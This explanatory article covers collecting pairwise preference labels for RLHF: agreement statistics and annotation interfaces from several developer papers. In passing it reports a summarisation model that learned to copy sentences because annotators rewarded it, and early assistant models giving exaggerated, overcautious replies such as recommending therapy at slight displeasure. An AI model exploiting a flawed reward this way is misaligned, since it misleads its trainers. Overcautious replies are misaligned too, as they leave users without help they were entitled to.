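# Collecting pairwise preference labels from people: annotation interfaces and the quality of annotators' judgements

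## What a pairwise preference label is and how its quality is measured

A pairwise preference label records which of two items a person judged better. The items, or candidates, can be two chatbot answers to one question, two summaries of one article, two video clips of a robot or two forecasts of one event. The person comparing them, called an annotator, may be a paid crowd worker, a specialist or a volunteer. AI developers use the labels to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished systems. In both cases they treat the labels as evidence of what people want, so mistakes in the labels affect what a model learns or where a system ranks.

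Developers rely on preferences mostly where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can settle which is better, but a reader can have a view. Lambert adds that people can often pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. Comparing can also be easier than rating, which means scoring one candidate by itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. In some of these tasks, they found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores, and just as useful for learning.

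### One labelling task

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like a chatbot to use stored facts about them, and it describes its labelling task in unusual detail. Crowd workers paid $14 an hour each compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT.

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings that week. The screen shows this question with Response A and Response B side by side. Response A says the choice depends on what "them" refers to and asks for the titles. Response B recommends watching one film on each of three evenings and mentions that the user relaxes by watching TV. The model had access to the user's stored memories, including one about a Spider-Man trilogy, when it wrote B but not when it wrote A. The screen does not show this. The instructions read: "Judge purely on which response you would prefer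 to receive as a user."

Below that question, the annotator can choose one of five answers: "much better" or "slightly better" for either response, or a middle option for two responses that seem equally good. This participant chose "B slightly better" and skipped the optional explanation box. The database stored the label `b_slightly` for that question and that pair of responses.

The stored label records which response the participant preferred and how strongly, but not why. The participant may have liked the reference to their habits, or may just have wanted a plan instead of a question. Another participant asked when to block out time for a presentation and got two rather similar schedules, one of them built around that person's productive noon hours. The participant chose "A much better", preferring the schedule written without memories, and again gave no explanation.

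Other tasks offer different answer options. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three annotators could choose only Response A, Response B or Tie. A forced choice leaves out the tie option. A strength scale, like the five-point one above, also records how much better the preferred candidate is.

The label also depends on how the annotator's answer is stored. Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as a triple: the first clip, the second clip, and a pair of weights showing which one the person preferred. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and a tie split it evenly. They left out comparisons where the annotator pressed "can't tell". According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preference data today reduces each answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" candidate. This turns `b_slightly` and `b_much` into the same label.

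### From labels to scores

RLHF has three steps. First, a model produces candidate outputs and people compare them. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to score candidates so that the ones people preferred get higher scores. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to judge every output themselves. The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained needed feedback on thousands of hours of play, and people labelled less than 1% of it.

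The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If candidate A has score sA and candidate B has score sB, then

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Suppose A scores 1.1 points more than B. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities the same. The model also predicts choices for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, then A leads C by 2.2, and people should choose A over C nine times in ten.

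Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to annotators' choices. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. When A scores 1.1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. The procedure adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all labels, which raises the scores of chosen candidates relative to rejected ones.

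Ranking uses the same arithmetic with one score per system instead of one per answer. Elo ratings in chess follow the same curve on a different scale, so a score gap of 1.1 corresponds to about 190 Elo points. Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two AI models, is the best-known example of ranking by pairwise votes.

### Measuring agreement

Nobody can look up the correct label for a matter of taste, so researchers usually check quality by having the same pair labelled again. They can ask other people and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same pair the same label, or ask the same person later and measure self-consistency, which is how often that person repeats their earlier label.

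*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of self-consistency. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response as before in 51 cases (68%), compared with an expected 40% if they had pressed the five buttons at random. They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) they had first labelled "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) they had first labelled "slightly better". For this reason, the study tested its models only on the "much better" labels. With so few repeats, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, though it is plausible that strong preferences last longer.

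A raw percentage is hard to interpret, because people who guess also agree some of the time. McHugh, in a 2012 review of the subject, traces the standard correction to this worry of the statistician Jacob Cohen. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the left-hand candidate half the time, they would both pick left on about 25 pairs and both pick right on another 25 by chance, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

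Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70, but one uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. Chance agreement is therefore 54% and kappa is 0.35, compared with 50% and 0.4 if both had used the two labels equally often. Annotators often differ in this way. Over the same 150 pairs in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the share of pairs that received one particular verdict ranged from 45% for one annotator to 55% for another. Chance agreement also depends on the number of options, and people who guess evenly among three agree only a third of the time.

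Kappa can give odd results when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, two annotators checked whether the preference was still valid in each of 400 situations. Both said yes every time, so raw agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

The way preference labels are coded can cause the same problem. Suppose two annotators each prefer system X to system Y in 95% of pairs, and they agree on 90% of the pairs. If the researcher codes the labels as "X" and "Y", chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. If the researcher codes the same judgements as "left" and "right", with the sides shuffled, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. Both values are correct, but the first measures whether the annotators agree on the few pairs where Y is better, while the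 second measures how often they agree on which answer is better. A kappa reported without a description of the categories is therefore close to meaningless.

Plain kappa also ignores the order of the labels. On a five-point strength scale, it treats a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "A much better" as equal to one between "A much better" and "B much better". *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, in which five experts graded online discussions from A to F, calls kappa inappropriate for such ordered grades and reports it only because other studies do. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, counts distant disagreements more heavily than near ones.

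Another measure, Kendall's W, suits tasks in which annotators put several candidates in order. It runs from 0 (no common trend) to 1 (identical rankings). First add up the ranks that each candidate received. If the annotators agree, some candidates collect low totals and others high ones; if they do not, the totals bunch together. In the notation of *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction*, the formula is

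W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of candidates, and S is the sum of the squared distances between each candidate's total and the average total. Take three annotators who rank four answers, with totals of 4, 6, 8 and 12. The average is 7.5, S is 35, and W is 420/540, or 0.78.

Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, reports that computational linguists customarily treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable annotation, though somewhat lower values are acceptable in some circumstances. He also warns against relying on one overall figure. In one of his examples, four annotators rated how coherent a talking computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 both for the whole set and for the replies that tried to answer the question, but it was 0.10, barely above chance, for the replies that dodged the question, which made up about half the data.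 The annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart, which raised the overall figure, but they could not agree on which evasive replies were more coherent. Similarly, overall agreement on a preference dataset that mixes obvious pairs with close ones can be high even when annotators agree little on the close ones.

### Reliability and validity

All these measures concern reliability, that is, whether the same pair gets the same answer again. Validity is whether the answer measures what the researcher meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may agree on something false because they share a prejudice.

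The textbook view is that reliability comes first because, as Artstein reasons, nobody should expect labels to be correct if annotators cannot reproduce each other's. This works when written guidelines define a right answer for every item, as they do in much linguistic annotation, but it fits personal preference less well. If the aim is to learn what each user would like to receive, two users can give opposite labels to the same pair and both labels can be valid. Each annotator's consistency with their own earlier labels is then more relevant than agreement between annotators, and low agreement may simply reflect differences in what people prefer.

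Self-consistency also can't show whether annotators understand a question in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful" in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences. One annotator may read it as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something they can act on. If each applies their own reading consistently, repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. Detecting it takes other methods, such as interviews about how people understood the question. If people want different things, a developer might personalise the model, but if they only read the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

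### Four things called noise

Researchers often call any unwanted variation in labels "noise". The word covers at least four different things, all of which can occur in an office coffee tasting where each colleague sips coffee A and coffee B and ticks a box for the one that tastes better.

A taster who means to tick A but ticks B has made a random error. Such errors favour neither coffee, and with enough tasters they mostly cancel out.

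Now suppose that B comes from a fresh pot and A has been standing for half an hour. Nearly everyone leans towards the hotter cup, although the question was about the beans. This is systematic bias, in which an irrelevant feature shifts judgements in a consistent direction. Adding more tasters will not help, because they all drink the same lukewarm A, and the bias may even make them agree more. Serving both coffees at the same temperature removes the bias.

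One person's preferences can also be unstable. Someone might pick the dark roast on Monday and the light one on Thursday, without making a mistake and with the cups served the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, because there is nothing in a routine greeting to have a preference about. They interpret another case differently, in which an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They suggest that the answer looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other, so the annotator was weighing real considerations and forming a preference on the spot. The scores alone look much the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on how the researchers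 interpret the content.

Finally, people can disagree because their tastes really differ. Maria likes bitter coffee and Tom can't stand it, and each would give the same answer on any day. Averaging their votes produces a result that describes neither of them.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from wavering or carelessness. Suppose A wins 75% of the votes in an office, which the formula turns into a score gap of 1.1. Three quarters of the office might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B, or every person might waver, choosing A three times out of four. Inter-annotator agreement is the same in both cases, because two randomly chosen colleagues agree 62.5% of the time. Self-consistency, which is how often a person makes the same choice when shown the pair again, is 100% in the first case and 62.5% in the second. However, agreement and self-consistency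 are also both 62.5% if everyone firmly prefers A but half of all ticks land at random. Separating carelessness from wavering therefore takes further evidence, such as check items, which are pairs with a known answer that show whether an annotator is paying attention.

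## The labelling interfaces that AI developers have described

Most of what outsiders know about preference labelling comes from developers' papers about their own projects. The more detailed papers reproduce the instructions and describe the screen, so readers can tell what annotators saw, what they had to decide and which answers they could give. Many also report how much annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers who designed the task. These two measures of agreement can differ a lot.

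### Judging robots and games from short clips

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 project watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each clip one to two seconds long. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

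The instructions told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and defined "better" for each task. For a robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors had to play a video game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips are hard to judge for someone who has never played. They also had to judge only what happened in the clip, so an agent got no credit for having reached a more advanced level.

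Annotators needed a while to understand the situation even in a very short clip, and for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. To make good use of annotators' time, the researchers aimed for the shortest clips at which this proportion held. They suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were confusing, which may explain why the agent never learned to beat its first level from human labels.

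Christiano and colleagues report no agreement figure, but unlike most later projects, they had a true score for most of their tasks. They trained a second set of agents on simulated labels that always favoured the clip with the higher score, and compared the results. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task, a robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus gave the agent less useful guidance.

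### How annotators came to reward copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators read a passage with four candidates below it and picked the best. The researchers offered four because an annotator who has read a long passage can judge several candidates with little extra effort.

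In an earlier version of the task, annotators gave ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped this version because they found it hard to tell good annotators from bad ones. Two careful people often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, an annotator could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy.

The brief instructions for summaries told annotators that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that is not in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

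After training on 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers. A baseline that simply took the first three sentences of the source did about as well, beating the human-written summaries for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

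Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions rewarded accuracy. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. If this explanation is right, the annotators correctly followed incomplete instructions.

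However, this does not explain why annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The researchers therefore suspected that annotators were mainly checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, which is very easy and would have let them work quickly. The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody recorded how the annotators read.

The agreement figures only weakly support the idea that annotators share a rule of thumb. On Reddit summaries, two annotators picked the same candidate 46% of the time, an annotator and a researcher 38% of the time, and two researchers 61% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Annotators would produce this pattern if they shared a rule of thumb that researchers did not use. But the first two figures have uncertainties of 2 and 5 points, so the gap between them could be chance. The order was reversed when the task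 was to choose the happiest story continuation, with 38% agreement between annotators and 44% between an annotator and a researcher. These numbers come from the paper's appendix, which lists every combination. The main text contradicts the appendix by giving 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and annotators.

The quality checks were poorly suited to catching a shortcut that many annotators shared. Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, had a small group of trusted annotators label many examples and kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these examples into the ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted annotators had also favoured copied summaries, freelancers would have done better on the check by doing the same. Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so by the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator,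 the model might already have learned from that person's answers.

A software bug in the same project showed how much one line of instructions can matter. The guidelines for happy story continuations told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished.

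### Training annotators to agree with researchers

Several of the same researchers returned to the Reddit posts a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team defined a good summary as one they considered good, and they worked hard to get annotators to judge summaries the same way. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators.

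New annotators went through paid training on a common set of pairs. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid annotators by the hour rather than by the pair, which removes one reason to rush. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

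The researchers also built their own website. Annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that A was better to confident that B was better. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with style, but gave no fixed rule for weighing them against each other.

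On pairs of summaries written by one small model, annotators chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), while two researchers agreed 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference may be due to chance. The project had also selected and trained annotators to agree with researchers, so the 77% partly reflects that preparation and is not evidence that ordinary Reddit readers would choose the same summaries.

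Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the closest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient annotators on the easiest pairs. Researchers who had discussed a pair agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of their earlier disagreement came from details that one of them had missed or weighed differently. Discussion can also produce agreement because one person gives way.

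Stiennon and colleagues also tested a cheaper remedy, taking the most common answer from three annotators who had labelled the same pair. That answer matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. They still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. The reward model learned less from labels that annotators gave with low confidence than from confident ones, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made it worse. Leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not help either.

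To check whether annotators' standards were shifting over the months, the researchers included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. The share of annotators who preferred the model's summary stayed roughly constant.

### Rankings, sliders and written reasons

OpenAI next collected labels for a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to rewriting a CV. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. The company selected them with a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also had to write careful replies to delicate requests.

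OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, because an annotator who misunderstands the request may get them all wrong in the same way. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

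The screened contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The rate was 77.3% in a second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test. The test selected people partly for their sensitivity to what different groups find offensive, and such people may well disagree more about borderline answers, which could explain the first group's lower agreement.

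Because other people had written the requests, the contractors also had to work out what each user wanted and skip requests that were too unclear. OpenAI at first asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

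For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had people hold live conversations with a model and mark their preference between replies on a sliding scale. It collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained on both at first gave the same exaggerated answer to almost any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic attributed this to putting too much weight on harmlessness and to its data collection, which had not taught the models what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The dataset became widely used, and a later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), found conceptual and quality problems in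 it.

Some later guidelines tell annotators to judge helpfulness separately from safety. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), annotators rated the helpfulness of single answers from 0 to 3 and had to disregard safety entirely, so an answer that helped with a dangerous request could score 3. InstructGPT's contractors might have marked the same answer down, though both projects called the quality "helpfulness".

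Nvidia asked annotators for more information about each pair. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators saw each request with two answers. They rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then they chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote down their reasons. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would commit to a choice and look closely at small differences. A seventh option covered pairs in which neither answer was valid.

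Because annotators both rated and compared the answers, the researchers could see what the comparison added. When two answers had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Overall, preferences closely followed the difference in ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. The order of the questions may explain part of this correlation, since someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 would contradict their own ratings by choosing the second. The researchers cannot separate this pressure from real agreement between the two measures with this design.

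Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw labels and 0.878 for the labels kept in the final dataset. Agreement rose because the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or their average rounded to zero. Such filtering raises agreement whatever the quality of the labels. If three people labelled every pair by tossing a coin, and a researcher kept only the pairs on which all three agreed, about a quarter of the pairs would remain, with perfect agreement. The raw figure is therefore the better guide to how well the annotators agreed.

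The rule also discards some pairs that a majority vote would keep. If two annotators rate Response 1 slightly better and a third rates Response 2 slightly better, the average is close to zero, so the rule discards the pair even though Response 1 won two votes to one.

Response 2 also won slightly more often than Response 1 in the dataset, taking 41.6% of pairs against 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether annotators favoured the answer they read later or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers.

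### Reports and search answers in 2026

Annotators now often compare candidates that take many minutes to read. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between long reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web. They published the guidelines they gave their 16 annotators, all of whom had at least a master's degree.

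The screen shows the query above two reports side by side, called Report 1 and Report 2. Software shuffles the order for each pair and hides which system wrote which report. The annotator must choose one, type a reason of one to three sentences and may add a confidence level. At least three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. The researchers ruled out ties after pilot studies in which, they say, tie votes were concentrated on borderline pairs and made those pairs the noisiest part of the data.

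Under the guidelines, annotators first note what the query requires, then read both reports in full without comparing them, then reread them side by side before deciding. If each report is better in some respects, fit with the query comes first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. Annotators are also warned against rewarding length, rich formatting or a large number of citations for their own sake.

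Annotators should spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the project flags any pair finished in under three minutes. At the recommended pace, three labels on each of more than 5,000 pairs take at least 2,500 hours. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could compare about 5,000 pairs of clips in roughly five hours.

The project uses several quality checks. New annotators label 20 practice pairs and must match the researchers' answers on at least 80%. Later, 5% of every batch consists of check items, and anyone whose accuracy on them drops below 80% over 50 items must stop and retrain. A lead annotator also audits a random 2% of the finished labels and all the low-confidence ones. The researchers calculate Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and review any batch in which it falls below 0.4. This threshold does not show how much agreement the project achieved.

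The check items come from the same practice set that annotators discussed when they joined, so some may remember the right answers. The 50-item window is hard to apply. If it means 50 items of any kind, it contains only two or three check items, and one mistake puts a careful annotator below 80%. If it means 50 check items, an annotator has to label about 1,000 pairs to fill it, roughly as many as the average annotator labelled in the whole project.

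*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese social platform RedNote collects preference labels for its AI search answers. Annotators first score each answer by itself for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side and give an overall preference. The first step is meant to protect minimum standards, so that a well-written answer with a false claim does not win on style.

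Two groups of annotators score the answers. The blind group sees only the query and the answer, much as a user would. The assisted group also sees the reasoning and evidence produced by the automated system that scores answers for training. This helps annotators spot plausible but false claims, but it may also lead them to trust the system's output too readily. When the two groups give different scores, senior experts decide the case and use it to clarify the standards. Comparing the groups shows how machine assistance influences scores, which would not be possible with a single group that saw everything. The comparison does not establish which group is right, and the experts' ruling becomes the standard.

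### Comparing the projects

The table compares seven of these projects. In all of them, a developer or supplier recruited the annotators, whereas public voting sites collect judgements from any visitor who chooses to vote.

| Project | Candidates | Question | Answer options | Annotators per pair | Quality checks | Agreement, or rule for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | In which clip do better things happen? | Left, right, tie, can't tell | One | Guide for each task; practice at the video games | None reported |
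| Ziegler and colleagues | Four story continuations or summaries | Which is best? | One of four | Usually one; five for 5% of queries | Check items based on trusted annotators' answers | Reddit summaries: 46% between annotators, 38% annotator with researcher, 61% between researchers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | Which is better, and how confident are you? | Nine-point scale | Usually one | Paid training, shared pairs, regular feedback | 77% annotator with researcher and 73% between researchers on one subset; 72% between annotators in the training data |
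| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Four to nine answers | Which answers are better? | A ranking | One person ranks each set | Screening test, training, shared chat room | 72.6% between screened annotators; 77.3% between unscreened annotators |
| Wang and colleagues | Two answers | Which is better, by how much and why? | Six strengths or "neither valid"; no tie | Three to five | Removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs | Weighted kappa between annotators: 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
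| Lv and colleagues | Two research reports | Which better meets the need in the query? | Forced choice with a reason | At least three | Practice pairs, check items, time limits, audits | Review of batches with Fleiss' kappa below 0.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Search answers | How good is each, and which is better overall? | Separate scores, then a preference | A blind group and an assisted group | Comparison of the two groups' scores | Senior experts decide conflicts |

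The percentages in the last column cannot be compared directly, because chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The kappa correction makes the two summarization projects roughly comparable, assuming that people who guess choose each option equally often. Corrected agreement between researchers was about the same in both projects, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020.

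The researchers therefore seem to have found the choice about as hard in both years, while annotators agreed with them much more in the second, so something in how OpenAI chose, instructed or supervised annotators probably made a difference. But the second project had two candidates instead of four, along with different models, longer instructions, a new website, direct contact with annotators and a slower cycle of data collection. Because these all changed at once, the figures cannot show which of them helped.

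Comparisons between other projects are even weaker, because agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see. Within the 2020 project, agreement varied by 20 points, more than the gap between that project's average and InstructGPT's. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, so their annotators had to choose between reports of similar quality.

### What developers disclose

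*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines RLHF as a kind of survey, since it collects and combines people's judgements, and as a kind of content moderation, since it determines what a model may say. The paper focuses on how developers select and instruct annotators. It finds that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research in several ways, including in defining the population that annotators are supposed to represent and in establishing that the questions measure what they should.

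Researchers have concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whether deployed systems serve people with different values. They base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, so the finding applies most directly to that company.

Lv and colleagues disclosed more, releasing their guidelines in Chinese and English along with the data, which is the only reason the weaknesses in their check items are visible. Even a fairly open paper can leave out what matters most. The InstructGPT paper states that annotators prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Its appendix excerpts the instructions for user requests from the final evaluations. These tell annotators that being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful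 for most tasks, the opposite of the priority used for the labels that trained the reward model.

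## How people have been asked to choose between forecasts

One forecast can be better than another because it is easier to understand or because it is more accurate. In the most careful experiments on comparing forecasts, people mainly judged the writing. Later projects have used preferences between predictions of sales, rain and traffic, though some of them computed the preferences with a formula instead of asking people.

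### Which wind forecast is clearer?

Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), tested whether people judge texts more reliably when comparing two or rating one at a time. One of their three tasks used wind forecasts for companies that run offshore oil rigs. Each forecast describes a table of wind directions and speeds in a line such as "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN FALLING VARIABLE 4-8 BY LATE EVENING". Ten computer programs had each written forecasts for the same 22 dates. The original human forecasts served as an eleventh system, bringing the total to 242 texts.

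In the preference version, annotators saw two forecasts written from the same data. They had one slider for clarity (how understandable the forecast was) and another for readability (how fluent it was). They moved each slider towards the better text, and further if their preference was stronger. The software stored the position as a number from −50 to +50, but annotators saw no numbers. The sliders started in the middle, which meant no preference. Annotators who wanted to leave one there had to tick a box, so that a forgotten slider would not count as a tie.

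In the rating version, annotators saw one forecast at a time and scored it from 1 to 7 on each quality. Each version had 22 annotators, and neither included a question about whether the forecast was right.

Annotators agreed more about clarity when they compared forecasts than when they rated them. Kendall's W, the measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.497 for ratings and 0.626 for comparisons. For readability, it was nearly the same, at 0.533 for ratings and 0.542 for comparisons. Among the 55 pairs that the eleven systems form, the difference in clarity was statistically significant for 34 with comparisons and 24 with ratings.

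### How much of the gain came from comparing?

The preference version had 1,210 trials, compared with 484 in the rating version. Each annotator saw each system ten times in the preference version but rated only two texts from each system in the rating version. Because an average of ten judgements is steadier than an average of two, annotators' rankings would agree more in the preference version even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating. The extra data also makes it easier for a difference to reach statistical significance.

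Belz and Kow also concluded that differences between systems explained more of the variation in preference scores than in ratings. For clarity, their measure, the F ratio, was 23.5 for ratings and 45.1 for preferences, but F ratios grow with the number of judgements. As shares of the total variation, these figures are 33% for ratings and 19% for preferences. The 19% is too low as a measure of quality, because a preference score also depends on which other system was in the pair. But the larger F ratio does not show that each comparison gave more information than a rating.

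The two versions also used different people. University staff gave the ratings, while current and recent linguistics students made the comparisons. People who study language may apply a word like "clarity" more uniformly.

The slider is a less likely explanation. *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) describes a follow-up on the same wind forecasts, in which 22 other staff members rated single texts with an unnumbered slider. Their agreement was 0.485 for clarity and 0.480 for readability, slightly lower than with the seven numbered options.

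The follow-up also shows how much W can change when the same people repeat the same task. The original staff members' agreement on the seven-point task fell from 0.497 to 0.453 for clarity and from 0.533 to 0.488 for readability. The preference version's gain of 0.009 for readability is much smaller than these changes, so it means little. Its gain of 0.129 for clarity is about three times as large as either change.

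Asking people to compare two forecasts for the same date helps cancel out differences between annotators and between dates. Some annotators are generous and others strict, which affected the wind forecast ratings but had no significant effect on the preferences, since a generous annotator cannot favour both texts in a pair. Similarly, complicated weather on a given date makes both forecasts harder to write.

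### The other two tasks

Belz and Kow's second task used introductions to Wikipedia articles about people. Computer programs had chosen how to refer to each person, for instance by full name, surname or pronoun. In the preference version, annotators compared each program's text with the original article. The third task used short descriptions, such as "the small blue fan", that should let a reader pick out one of seven pictures. The table gives the ratings result first and the preference result second.

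| Texts and quality judged | Annotators | Trials | Kendall's W | Significant differences between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind forecasts, clarity | 22, 22 | 484, 1,210 | 0.497, 0.626 | 24, 34 of 55 |
| Wind forecasts, readability | 22, 22 | 484, 1,210 | 0.533, 0.542 | 23, 32 of 55 |
| Wikipedia texts, clarity | 10, 10 | 300, 300 | 0.543, 0.717 | 19, 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia texts, fluency | 10, 10 | 300, 300 | 0.760, 0.725 | 27, 24 of 45 |
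| Picture descriptions, clarity | 8, 28 | 896, 3,136 | 0.471, 0.573 | 7, 19 of 28 |
| Picture descriptions, fluency | 8, 28 | 896, 3,136 | 0.676, 0.654 | 15, 22 of 28 |

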